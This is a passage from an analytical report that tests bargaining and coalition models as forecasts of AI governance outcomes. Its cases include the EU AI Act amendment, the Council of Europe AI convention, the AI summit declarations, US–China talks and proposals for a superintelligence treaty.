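The ranking of the formulas depends on where one places the new mandate. A reader who thinks "elaborate" commits governments to little more than discussion might put it at 40, while one who thinks it effectively means "negotiate" might put it at 60.

| Forecast | Error if the outcome is 40 | If it is 50 | If it is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 16 parties (56.3) | 16.3 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
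| Capability-weighted average (41.5) | 1.5 | 8.5 | 18.5 |
| Weighted median (25) | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| Veto rule's upper limit (50) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The capability-weighted average forecasts best in the first column and the plain average in the last. In the middle column, the veto rule does no better than always guessing 50. One negotiation with adjustable scores can't show which method is better.

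A more useful comparison would be with forecasts published before 16 November. Four days before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether it would be "another missed opportunity". That headline expresses doubt but gives no probability to score. A good forecasting question would have been whether the new mandate would contain the word "negotiate". Experts, prediction markets and language models could all have produced a probability, and the final document would have settled the question.

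A careful reader of the September statements might also have guessed the result without a formula. Every party listed in the table wanted the group to continue. Treaty supporters rejected a simple extension, and the United States and Russia avoided asking for negotiations. A mandate between a simple extension and negotiations was the obvious compromise, though that is easier to see in hindsight.

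Forecasters have a chance to do this properly for the next decision. By the end of 2028, the expert group has to recommend a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. A new scale could place no agreed text at 0, a non-binding framework at 50 and a binding protocol at 100. If the United States still prefers voluntary norms, it will be at 50, equally far from both other outcomes. Under the veto rule, it would then count as indifferent between a protocol and no agreed text, which is almost certainly wrong. Whether it would block a protocol depends on how much it would mind the Geneva talks ending without an agreed text. Forecasters should record their estimates of that before the talks begin, and revise them if treaty supporters start preparing negotiations elsewhere.

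## The European Union's AI Act and its 2026 amendment

In Geneva, any government could block a decision on autonomous weapons, but the European Union makes its laws by majority vote among institutions that bargain with each other all year. Researchers have also tested bargaining models more thoroughly on EU laws than on anything else. If the models can forecast any AI negotiation, they should be able to forecast those over the EU's AI Act. Governments and the European Parliament have negotiated over the Act twice, agreeing on the original law in December 2023 and on an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in May 2026.

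The amendment mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI. The compromise model predicts the new dates almost exactly, but both sides had proposed the same dates in their opening positions, so anyone who had read those would have predicted them too. The model is less accurate on the issues the two sides disagreed about.

### Written opening positions

Only the European Commission can propose an EU law. As *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains, the draft then goes to the directly elected Parliament and to the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Each adopts its own version, then negotiators from all three institutions meet privately in "trilogues" to agree on a common text.

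A forecaster therefore has a written position from each institution on every article, which the Geneva talks didn't provide. For the amendment, the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) puts the three versions side by side. It was a restricted document, but the news service Table.Media published it.

### The postponement in months

The Act's high-risk rules cover stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and those for products a year later. But the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

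*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) describes the Commission's proposal for a conditional start. Once the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, companies would have six months to comply for stand-alone systems and twelve for products. Even without that confirmation, the rules would apply by 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products. The Council and Parliament both dropped the condition and kept those final dates.

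| Delay in months | Stand-alone systems | AI in products |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 |
| Commission | 6 to 16 | 0 to 12 |
| Council | 16 | 12 |
| Parliament | 16 | 12 |
| Compromise forecast, three equal parties | 14.3 | 10 |
| Compromise forecast, Council and Parliament only | 16 | 12 |
| Outcome | 16 | 12 |

The Commission's range starts at six months because the Commission could have confirmed that the tools were ready as soon as the amendment took effect in late July 2026. The three-party forecast puts the Commission at the midpoint of its range. The two-party forecast is probably better, since the Commission takes part in trilogues but only the Council and Parliament can adopt the law.

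Always guessing the middle of the range would have given 8 months for stand-alone systems, which was 8 months off. Beating that guess is a poor test of the model, because any method that used the negotiating positions would have done so. Before the decisive talks, the law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* said that both institutions had chosen the fixed dates and that these would "likely survive". It also expected a deal by 28 April, but the deal came nine days later.

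### Four disputes that remained

By 17 April, negotiators had settled most of the text. These four points were still open, and each has a clear position at either end:

| Dispute | Council (0) | Parliament (100) | Outcome | Outcome on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time for existing AI systems to start marking AI-generated content | 6 months | 3 months | 4 months | 67 |
| Delay before a new ban on "nudification" apps applies | 6 months | None | 4 months | 33 |
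| Product-safety laws moved out of the Act's main high-risk regime | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 8 |
| The EU AI Office's exclusive authority over some AI systems | Keep | Remove | Kept | 0 |

The outcomes come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the months count from 2 August 2026. Parliament's version had no separate start date for the ban, so the table assumes that it would have applied at once. (The Council of the EU's *Timeline* describes the marking period as three months, but the deadline of 2 December makes it four.)

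With equal weights, the compromise model predicts 50 on all four issues, because the only two parties define the ends of the scale. In a negotiation like this, the model can improve on always guessing 50 only if the analyst knows which party is stronger or cares more.

Thomson's published estimates, based on earlier EU laws, gave Parliament at most 30 per cent of the Council's influence. With capabilities of 100 for the Council and 30 for Parliament, the forecast is 3,000 ÷ 130, or about 23.

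| Absolute error | Marking | Start of ban | Product laws | AI Office | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (50) | 17 | 17 | 42 | 50 | 31 |
| Thomson's weights (23) | 44 | 10 | 15 | 23 | 23 |
| Council gets its way (0) | 67 | 33 | 8 | 0 | 27 |

Thomson's weights give the lowest mean error, which is mildly encouraging because he estimated them long before these talks. But with only four issues, coding one differently could change the ranking. An error of 23 points is also about as large as the compromise model's error on the 162 older EU issues.

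No fixed pair of weights fits all four results. Parliament would need twice the Council's weight to produce the outcome on marking, while the Council would need eleven times Parliament's to produce the outcome on product laws. Parliament may have cared more about marking, or the two may have traded concessions across issues, as the exchange model assumes. Negotiators also chose the same date, 2 December 2026, for the marking deadline and the start of the ban. Separate averages would have put the marking deadline in mid-December and the start of the ban in early November. A single date is simpler for companies, but a formula that treats each issue separately can't reflect that.

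### Germany and the machinery law

The largest dispute was over products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under the original Act, high-risk AI in these products had to comply with both the Act and the product law. Parliament wanted to move all 12 product laws to a list where the Act's high-risk rules mostly don't apply directly.

The Council's note recorded "no support" among governments for this. *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on 23 April that governments largely opposed it and that it was the main sticking point. Bertuzzi was right about the sticking point, since the talks on 28 April collapsed after 12 hours over AI in products (The Next Web, *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes*, 2026).

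The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had told German chief executives that he would push to exempt industrial AI from the Act where possible, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. On 7 May, negotiators agreed to move only the machinery law. Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* notes that they also considered exempting medical devices and toys but kept them under the Act. Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that Germany had hoped for more but accepted the result.

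Suppose an analyst had responded to Merz's speech by moving Germany's position from 0 to 100 and leaving the other governments at 0. Germany has about 19 per cent of the EU's population, so the Council's population-weighted position would rise to 19. With equal weights for the Council and Parliament, the forecast would rise from 50 to 59, or from six laws to seven. German pressure probably did help to move a law, so the change would be in the right direction, but it would make the forecast less accurate because the original forecast of 50 was already much too high.

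The veto rule is more accurate here. Most governments were content with the existing arrangement, so the rule predicts that no laws will move, but one did.

The best clue was a note in which the Council asked governments which of four fallback options they could accept. The most generous option included moving "some sectoral laws, for example the Machinery Regulation". A forecaster who had read the note would have known roughly how far the Council might go. Governments seldom reveal this, but a forecaster who has such a document should probably trust it over a formula.

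Counting laws is also a crude way to score the result. Machinery probably matters far more to German industry than cable cars do, and the amendment lets the Commission limit some of the Act's duties where another product law gives equal protection. Someone who thought these concessions important might score the outcome at 30 instead of 8, which would reduce the equal-weight forecast's error from 42 to 20.

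Treating Parliament as one party hides another trade. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, left-wing members concentrated on winning the nudification ban and made concessions to the right on industry exemptions because they expected governments to reject the exemptions anyway. If so, a score of 100 overstates how hard Parliament as a whole would fight for the exemptions.

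### General-purpose models and the late French objection

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act included no specific duties for their developers. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and such duties were a major topic by the time the trilogues began in June 2023. A bargaining model built in 2021 would have had no issue scale for these duties.

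A scale for the later talks could look like this:

| Point | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | No specific duties |
| 25 | Codes of conduct without penalties |
| 50 | Binding transparency duties |
| 75 | Transparency duties, plus safety duties for the most powerful models |
| 100 | Safety duties for all such models |

Parliament's June 2023 position belongs at about 100. The Council's December 2022 position is harder to place because it would have extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the details for later. If the Council's position is placed at 50, averaging the two positions with equal weight gives a forecast of 75, the same as the final law's position.

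In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy backed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for these models. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reports that France and Germany feared for domestic companies such as the French startup Mistral. Mistral did not exist when the Council adopted its position, so even the best experts could not have told interviewers in 2022 about France's concern for it.

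The effect on the forecast depends on how an analyst combines the positions of 27 governments into one Council position. Here the three governments are at 25 and the other 24 stay at 50.

| How the Council's position is formed | Council | Forecast with Parliament at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the three governments moved | 50 | 75 |
| Average, one vote per government | 47 | 74 |
| Average, weighted by population | 38 | 69 |
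| The three governments get their way | 25 | 62.5 |

The last row is plausible because of the Council's voting rule. Four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block a law. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 per cent between them, so they needed only one more country.

All four forecasts are within 13 points of the outcome, but anyone building this scale today already knows how the talks ended. The step at 75 describes the final law, which sets stricter duties for only the most powerful models. That idea gained ground in the autumn of 2023, and an analyst building the scale in June 2023 might have left it out.

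The veto rule predicts this issue poorly if failure to agree is scored as 0, meaning no duties, because the three governments would then accept nothing above 50. But they could not block these duties without delaying the whole Act, months before a European election. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023) describes the pressure to finish and a 22-hour session. Models of the euro reforms had the same problem when they set the status quo separately for each issue.

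None of these calculations gives the chance that the talks would fail. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the European Parliament, said that when Parliament's team walked out of a meeting in November, he would have put the chance of success at "maybe 0% or 10%". Negotiators reached a deal about a month later.

### Two ways to score police facial recognition

Police use of live facial recognition in public places was another major dispute in 2023. The Commission had proposed a ban with exceptions, such as searching for missing children. The Council wanted broader exceptions, and Parliament wanted a complete ban. The final law allows exceptions but requires approval from a judge or an independent authority.

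If an analyst treats this as a yes-or-no question about whether to ban all live use, the Council is at 0, Parliament is at 100 and the outcome is 0. The equal-weight forecast of 50 is wrong by 50 points.

Another analyst might put broad exceptions at 0, the Commission's exceptions at 25, exceptions with stronger safeguards at 50 and a complete ban at 100. The same forecast would be exactly right on this scale. Both scales are reasonable, which is another reason to choose one before the talks end.

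### The ban that was not in the proposal

Nudification apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not address them. The Council and Parliament each added a ban in March 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. The Council's version also covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and by mid-April negotiators had agreed to prohibit both. Under the amendment, both bans apply from 2 December 2026.

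A model built on the Commission's proposal would not have included the ban. By the time an analyst could have added it, the two institutions had agreed on the principle and were discussing the wording.

The Council and Parliament had added three of the five topics that the Council's April note listed for the next trilogue: the ban, the transfer of product laws, and a later deadline for governments to set up "sandboxes", where companies can test AI under supervision. The Commission's proposal had raised only the other two, the powers of the AI Office and the marking deadline.

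Waiting for both positions solves much of this problem but leaves little time. Parliament adopted its position on the amendment in late March 2026, and negotiators reached a deal about six weeks later, on 7 May. A team that needed several weeks to interview experts would have finished just before the deal. For the original Act, almost six months passed between Parliament's position and the deal.

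An analyst could first run the bargaining model on the proposal, then rerun it after each institution adopts its position. Before the first run, the analyst would also benefit from asking experts or language models to estimate what the bargaining model can't, such as the probability that the final law will contain a ban missing from the proposal. A recent scandal would be a good reason to raise that estimate.

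### What to do about lobbyists

CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for exactly the fixed dates that the amendment made law. Telecoms companies wanted high-risk rules to start a year after standards were in place. Consumer and digital rights groups objected to the delay, though they succeeded in reversing the Commission's proposal to drop a duty to register some systems.

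CCIA Europe's success is weak evidence of influence, because the dates it asked for were the Commission's own final deadlines. It also asked for twelve months to comply with the marking rule but got four.

Adding lobbyists to the model as extra parties can make it less accurate. For the marking deadline, the Council wanted 6 months and Parliament wanted 3, which gives an average of 4.5. Adding CCIA Europe, which wanted 12, with equal weight raises the forecast to 7 months, longer than either institution wanted. The model would also count lobbyists' influence twice if they had already persuaded a government. A model should usually include only the parties that can vote, with lobbying used as evidence of how those parties' positions might change.

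The best published data on these groups come from *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023), which analysed responses to public consultations on European AI rules. Every type of group supported some regulation, but businesses worried less about AI's risks and wanted laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. An analyst might therefore have expected France to become more cautious about regulation as its AI companies grew, though the study doesn't show that governments follow their companies.

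### Has anyone run a bargaining model on the Act?

No published study appears to have used a formal bargaining model to forecast the outcome of negotiations over the AI Act or its 2026 amendment. The nearest studies address related questions. Lake (2026), a master's thesis, compared the beliefs that groups expressed in a 2020 consultation with the content of the adopted Act. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used language models to simulate votes, including one on the AI Act, but simulating a vote on a finished law doesn't predict the law's content.

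Better data may soon be available. The newest DEU dataset, whose files are under embargo, covers the parliamentary term in which the Act passed. For governments' positions, Bicchi and Arregui point to a separate dataset of Council debates. If these sources cover the Act, researchers could compare the models using positions scored by people with no stake in the result.

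## The Council of Europe convention, AI summit declarations and the proposed G20 compact

The bargaining models covered so far start from a fixed list of parties, but the main unknown for a treaty or summit declaration is often who will join. Unlike an EU law, which applies in all 27 member states, including those whose ministers voted against it, a treaty applies only to the governments that join it. A summit declaration means little without the countries whose companies build the most advanced AI.

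### A treaty with two ways to cover companies

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, a convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and other non-members helped draft it.

The negotiators' main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The European Commission wanted it to. The United States, reportedly with support from Britain, Canada and Japan, wanted it to cover public bodies and let each country decide whether to include companies. Leaving companies out would have excluded most of the organisations that develop AI, but insisting on including them might have kept the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, from joining.

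The negotiators settled this by using different verbs in Article 3, which the Swedish legal site lagen.nu reproduces. Each party must "apply" the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. A party can do this by applying the convention's obligations to those companies or by taking other appropriate measures, and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. The treaty exempts national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

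Parties to the Council of Europe convention can apply its obligations to companies directly or take other appropriate measures. According to the Dutch government's treaty database in October 2026, Norway had declared that it would apply the obligations directly, the EU had said it would do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine had chosen other measures.

By then the convention had 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe members, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Because the EU's signature covers its 27 member states, only four of the Council's 46 members (Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey) were not covered. But only the EU had ratified the convention, in May 2026. It was not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. A 2024 prediction of wide participation would have been right about signatures but, so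 far, badly wrong about ratifications.

### Why the menu has no single score

On an issue scale for this dispute, 0 could mean that the treaty does not cover companies, 50 that each party addresses them through its own measures, and 100 that the treaty's obligations apply to them directly. Norway and the EU would be at 100 and Ukraine at 50, for an average of 83. If the other 18 signatories all choose their own measures, the average falls to 55. If they all apply the obligations directly, it rises to 98.

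A researcher who wanted to score a forecast in May 2024 would therefore have had to wait for governments to declare their choices, which most still haven't done. Even then the score might not be final, since the convention lets parties change their declarations.

The researcher could instead score the text at 50, the minimum it requires of any party. That score is clear, but no single point on the scale can capture why negotiators like menus. Suppose that Europe is at 100, the United States is at 0 and they have equal weight. The compromise model predicts a common rule at 50. With a menu, the United States can still do no more than 50 requires, while Europe applies 100 at home. Europe is better off than under the common rule, and the United States is no worse off unless it objects to stricter rules for American companies in Europe.

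A forecaster who expects an agreement to offer a menu of options should predict the minimum that every party must do, which governments will join, and which option each will choose. A bargaining model is suited to the first prediction. The other two probably depend more on domestic law and politics than on the negotiations.

### Four summits and their signatures

Summit declarations are not legally binding and need no ratification, so governments take on almost no legal obligations by signing them. Even so, major powers have refused to sign. The main series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and its latest meeting was in New Delhi in February 2026.

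| Summit | What the text asked of governments | Countries signing | US | China | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Recognise that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and cooperate on understanding the risks | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Work towards thresholds for severe risks from advanced AI | 27 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
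| Paris, February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive, safe and sustainable | About 60 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Support voluntary initiatives to spread AI's benefits and make it trustworthy | Almost 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One simple theory is that weaker texts attract more signatures. The raw counts support it, since the Seoul statement, the most specific of the four texts, had the fewest signatories and the two vaguest had the most.

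But the hosts also invited more countries over time. All 28 countries at Bletchley signed, compared with about 60 of the roughly 100 represented in Paris. The Bletchley text was signed by a larger share of those present, even though it contained a much starker warning about risk.

Britain's refusal in Paris is even harder to reconcile with the theory. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough. A stronger text might have won Britain's signature, but it would probably have made the United States even less likely to sign, since Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at the same summit. A model with a single scale for "strength" would put the two governments at opposite ends, even though both refused to sign.

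Cause and effect may also run the other way, because hosts circulate drafts beforehand and can remove whatever an important guest won't sign. A vague text with many signatures may show only that the host wanted every guest to sign. To test the theory properly, a researcher would need the early drafts and a record of who objected to each.

These summits provide a baseline for forecasts of participation. The US, China, the UK and the EU made 12 decisions on whether to sign at the last three summits. Predicting that each will do what it did at the previous summit is right 6 times out of 12, no better than tossing a coin. Predicting that everyone will sign is right 9 times. A more elaborate method has to beat that, and it should be judged mainly on the three refusals, because a host would want to know about those in advance.

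### Barrett's test for a stable coalition

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked which countries would stay in a treaty when nobody can force them to. He used a test from the theory of price cartels, under which a coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Here is a simple version with ten identical countries. A country that contributes, for instance by making its AI companies follow costly safety rules, pays 1. Its contribution gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.4. If *k* countries contribute, the payoffs are:

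contributor = 0.4*k* − 1

non-contributor = 0.4*k*

A country acting alone would contribute 1 and get back 0.4, so it contributes nothing. A coalition's members decide together and contribute only if that leaves them better off than if none did. Two members would each get 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so they don't contribute. Three would each get 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so they do.

If a member leaves the coalition of three, the remaining two stop contributing and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.2 to 0, so no member leaves. An outsider gets 1.2 without contributing and would get only 0.6 as the fourth member, so it doesn't join.

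A coalition of four is unstable. Each member gets 0.6, but a member that leaves gets 1.2 while the other three carry on. Members of any larger coalition also gain by leaving, so three is the only stable size.

If all ten countries contributed, each would get 3, for a total of 30. The stable coalition produces a total of 9, and most of that goes to the seven outsiders. More generally, the stable size is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up, which leads to an uncomfortable result:

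| Benefit of one contribution to each country | Stable coalition | Total payoff if all ten contribute | Total payoff with the stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 30 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 50 | 10 |

Fewer countries cooperate as the gains from cooperation grow. When each contribution is very valuable, a small group finds it worthwhile to keep cooperating without the others, so the others can leave without ending the cooperation.

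The model also casts doubt on the theory about weaker texts. Halving what each member must do halves both the cost and the benefit, so the ratio stays at 2.5 and the stable coalition still has three members. (In a model Barrett studied later, with repeated cooperation and punishments for cheating, asking less of each country can bring in more of them.) If a declaration imposes no cost, the model gives no country a reason to stay out, so it can't explain the American and British refusals in Paris, which presumably had political reasons.

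### Where AI differs from the model

Barrett had environmental problems in mind, and several of his simplest model's assumptions fit AI badly.

Countries differ widely, and the most capable AI models come mainly from American and Chinese companies. Suppose that a country gives up 1 by adopting safety rules, and that rules in the United States and in China would each give everyone 0.6, while rules in any other country would give everyone 0.02. The United States and China then form a stable pair, with each getting 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. If either leaves, the other stops too. Rules in another fifty countries would together add only about 1.7 times as much as rules in one of the two leaders, and those countries would have little reason to adopt them, so the number of signatories would be a poor measure of such an agreement.

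Members of an AI agreement could also reserve some benefits for one another, such as advanced chips, security warnings or help with testing, whereas no country can keep a cleaner atmosphere to itself. Suppose this help is worth 0.7 to each member in the example with ten countries. The net cost of membership is then 0.3, less than the 0.4 a country gets from its own contribution, so all ten join. A modest reward, however, could reduce participation. If the help is worth only 0.5, the net cost is also 0.5, and the stable coalition shrinks from three members to two because two are now enough to make contributing worthwhile.

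The model also assumes that all governments agree on how large the benefits are. But they disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and some may consider slower development a loss. A country that stays out may do more than free-ride, because it could overtake members whose companies have slowed down. In the model, this would be an extra payoff for leaving, and an extra payoff above 0.2 would break up even the coalition of three.

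For these reasons, nobody should use the number three as a forecast for AI. The test is still useful because an analyst who applies it has to ask what each government would get by staying out, which a table of positions, salience and capability doesn't show.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles:

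1. People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves good purposes, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The proposed G20 compact has no draft text. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the principles were "the start of a conversation about global guardrails", according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the Miami summit in December 2026, and its AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before then. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, puts the Manchester summit in November 2027 but warns that the timeline could change dramatically.

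The first principle would be useless as an issue scale because nobody will argue for uncontrollable AI. The third is more promising, since independent checks could be absent from the text, voluntary or compulsory, and the experts doing them might work for the developer, a government or an international body. An analyst can write such a scale now, but the eventual dispute may be about something else, as happened with the EU's AI Act.

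Britain's position is public, but the American one is harder to score. In September, *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) described Burnham's plan for global AI rules as one that President Trump rejects. Two months later, Burnham attributed the word "guardrails" to Trump. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), which summarises an analysis by Politico, describes American reservations and Chinese ambitions as obstacles. These reports are enough to identify which governments might obstruct an agreement, but not to assign a number to either one's position.

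Salience can change just as quickly. Burnham admitted that he had at first needed persuading to appoint a cabinet minister for AI, and said it was unthinkable how much more important the subject had become during his four months in office. A salience score of 40 for Britain might have looked reasonable in July but far too low by November, and the Manchester summit is still eleven months away.

The status quo is also unclear. If the G20 agrees on nothing, national AI laws stay as they are, but Britain could still gather a smaller group. The headline in Enikos refers to a "coalition of the willing". G20 members have also found other ways around a refusal. At Hamburg in 2017, the leaders' declaration noted the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and then stated the other members' commitment to it. In Johannesburg in 2025, the United States boycotted the summit and the others issued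 a declaration anyway. An objection may therefore not stop the text, despite the usual consensus rule.

### Talks between the United States and China

If two leading countries matter more than a long list of signatories, their direct talks may be more important than the Compact. Those talks also show that relying on public positions is risky.

When Xi Jinping and Trump met in Washington in September 2026, Xi urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Yet officials from both countries had just held talks on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue"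 would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

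An analyst who relied on the September speeches might have put Trump at 0 and Xi at 60 on a scale of joint safety measures. With equal weights, the compromise model predicts 30. The veto rule predicts 0, since Trump would prefer no measures to any. The veto rule's forecast was wrong, because both governments agreed to something.

The forecast of 30 can't be scored until somebody publishes the terms, because "minimum guardrails" could be at 10 or 50 on the same scale. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. BigGo Finance reports that the presidents discussed superintelligence without defining it.

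Treating AI as a separate negotiation is also risky. The Shenzhen meeting covered tariffs, farm exports and oil shipments, and the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before it. Either president could make a concession on AI to get something on trade. The exchange model can represent such deals in principle, but an analyst would need salience scores for every issue on the agenda, and the two governments are unlikely to reveal them.

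### Proposals for a treaty on superintelligence

Some campaigners and researchers want governments to go much further and prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The following month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used to train AI and monitors the chips that supply it.

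Detailed treaty language makes it easy to build issue scales, such as one for the limit on computing power. But a draft from a research institute is not evidence of what governments want, so it would be a mistake to enter its terms into a model as anyone's position.

Barrett's basic model fits particularly poorly here because it assumes that each country's contribution helps regardless of what the others do, whereas a ban might be nearly worthless if one capable country ignored it. Suppose that there are ten such countries, that complying lowers a country's payoff by 1, and that each gains 4 only if all ten comply. A country that left while the others complied would reduce its own payoff from 3 to 0, so all ten would stay in.

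The difficulty is that each government has to trust all the others to comply. If a government thinks each of the other nine has an independent 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that they all will is 0.9⁹, or about 38.7 per cent. Its expected benefit is then 4 × 0.387 ≈ 1.5, which is more than it gives up by complying. If it puts each chance at 80 per cent, the expected benefit is only about 0.5, and it refuses to comply. If only two countries can build superintelligence, an 80 per cent chance is enough, because the expected benefit is 3.2.

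Forecasters should therefore spend more time estimating how many countries could break a ban, and whether inspectors could catch them, than studying fine differences between governments' stated positions. Both estimates will be guesses for now, and the number of countries able to break a ban could rise as chips and training methods improve.

### What a forecaster could do before there is a draft

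| Input | Manchester Compact | US–China talks | Superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | G20 members known; a smaller group possible | Known | A guess beyond the two leading countries |
| Issue scales | Four principles, no draft text | Terms undefined | Draft clauses from researchers |
| Positions | British principles public; others mostly guesses | Public, but change quickly | Mostly guesses |
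| Salience and resolve | Guesses | Guesses | Guesses |
| Capability | Rough estimates from AI companies and chips | Rough estimates | Rough estimates |
| Result of failure | Partly known | Partly known | A guess |

So many of the inputs are guesses that a full bargaining simulation would produce a misleadingly precise number. It makes more sense to start with membership. In the hypothetical talks on incident reporting, the compromise forecast was 46 with all four governments and 68 without Party A. If Party B also left, C and D would probably agree on about 81. For each possible group, the analyst can ask whether any member would leave, given the text that the others would then adopt.

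Party B wants a duty at 40. If it stayed outside the group, it could read C's and D's incident reports without having a duty of its own. If it joined, it would have to accept a duty at 68 but could keep the others from going to 81. To forecast whether B will join, the analyst also needs to know how much it values other countries' duties compared with its own freedom. Researchers don't usually ask about this in interviews for bargaining models.

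A forecaster can also ask experts or language models for the probability of each combination of text and membership. For the Manchester Compact, the answers might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | US endorses | US doesn't endorse |
|---|---|---|
| Text requires independent checks of developers | 5% | 20% |
| Text makes checks voluntary or omits them | 45% | 15% |

The remaining 15 per cent is the chance that there will be no text on AI. In total, the United States has a 50 per cent chance of endorsing a text, and compulsory checks have a 25 per cent chance. Multiplying these as if they were independent would give a 12.5 per cent chance of both. The table gives only 5 per cent because compulsory checks are more likely if Britain gives up on American support.

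Forecasters could record such a table before the Miami summit and revise it when the AI Security Institute publishes its standards, when Britain circulates a draft and when a major power objects. Once governments have taken positions on disputed clauses, forecasters could run a bargaining model and compare its accuracy with that of the recorded tables.

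## Technical standards for AI

Laws and treaties on AI leave much of the detail to technical standards. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but committees of experts work out how developers should test for this. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but if they follow one that the European Commission has accepted, they get a *presumption of conformity*, meaning regulators assume they comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The wording of a standard can therefore matter as much to a company as the wording of the law.

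Economists' formal models of standards committees mostly predict how long an agreement will take, whereas the bargaining models in earlier sections predict its content.

### The committees and their members

ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, have a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint committee called JTC 21, which is writing the standards for the AI Act.

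The members of these committees are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. Each body gathers domestic opinions through a "mirror committee" and nominates experts, many of whom work for companies. A multinational company can take part through several countries. JTC 21 is unusually large. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports more than 300 experts from 24 countries at JTC 21's May 2025 meeting, and over 1,000 more specialists in the mirror committees.

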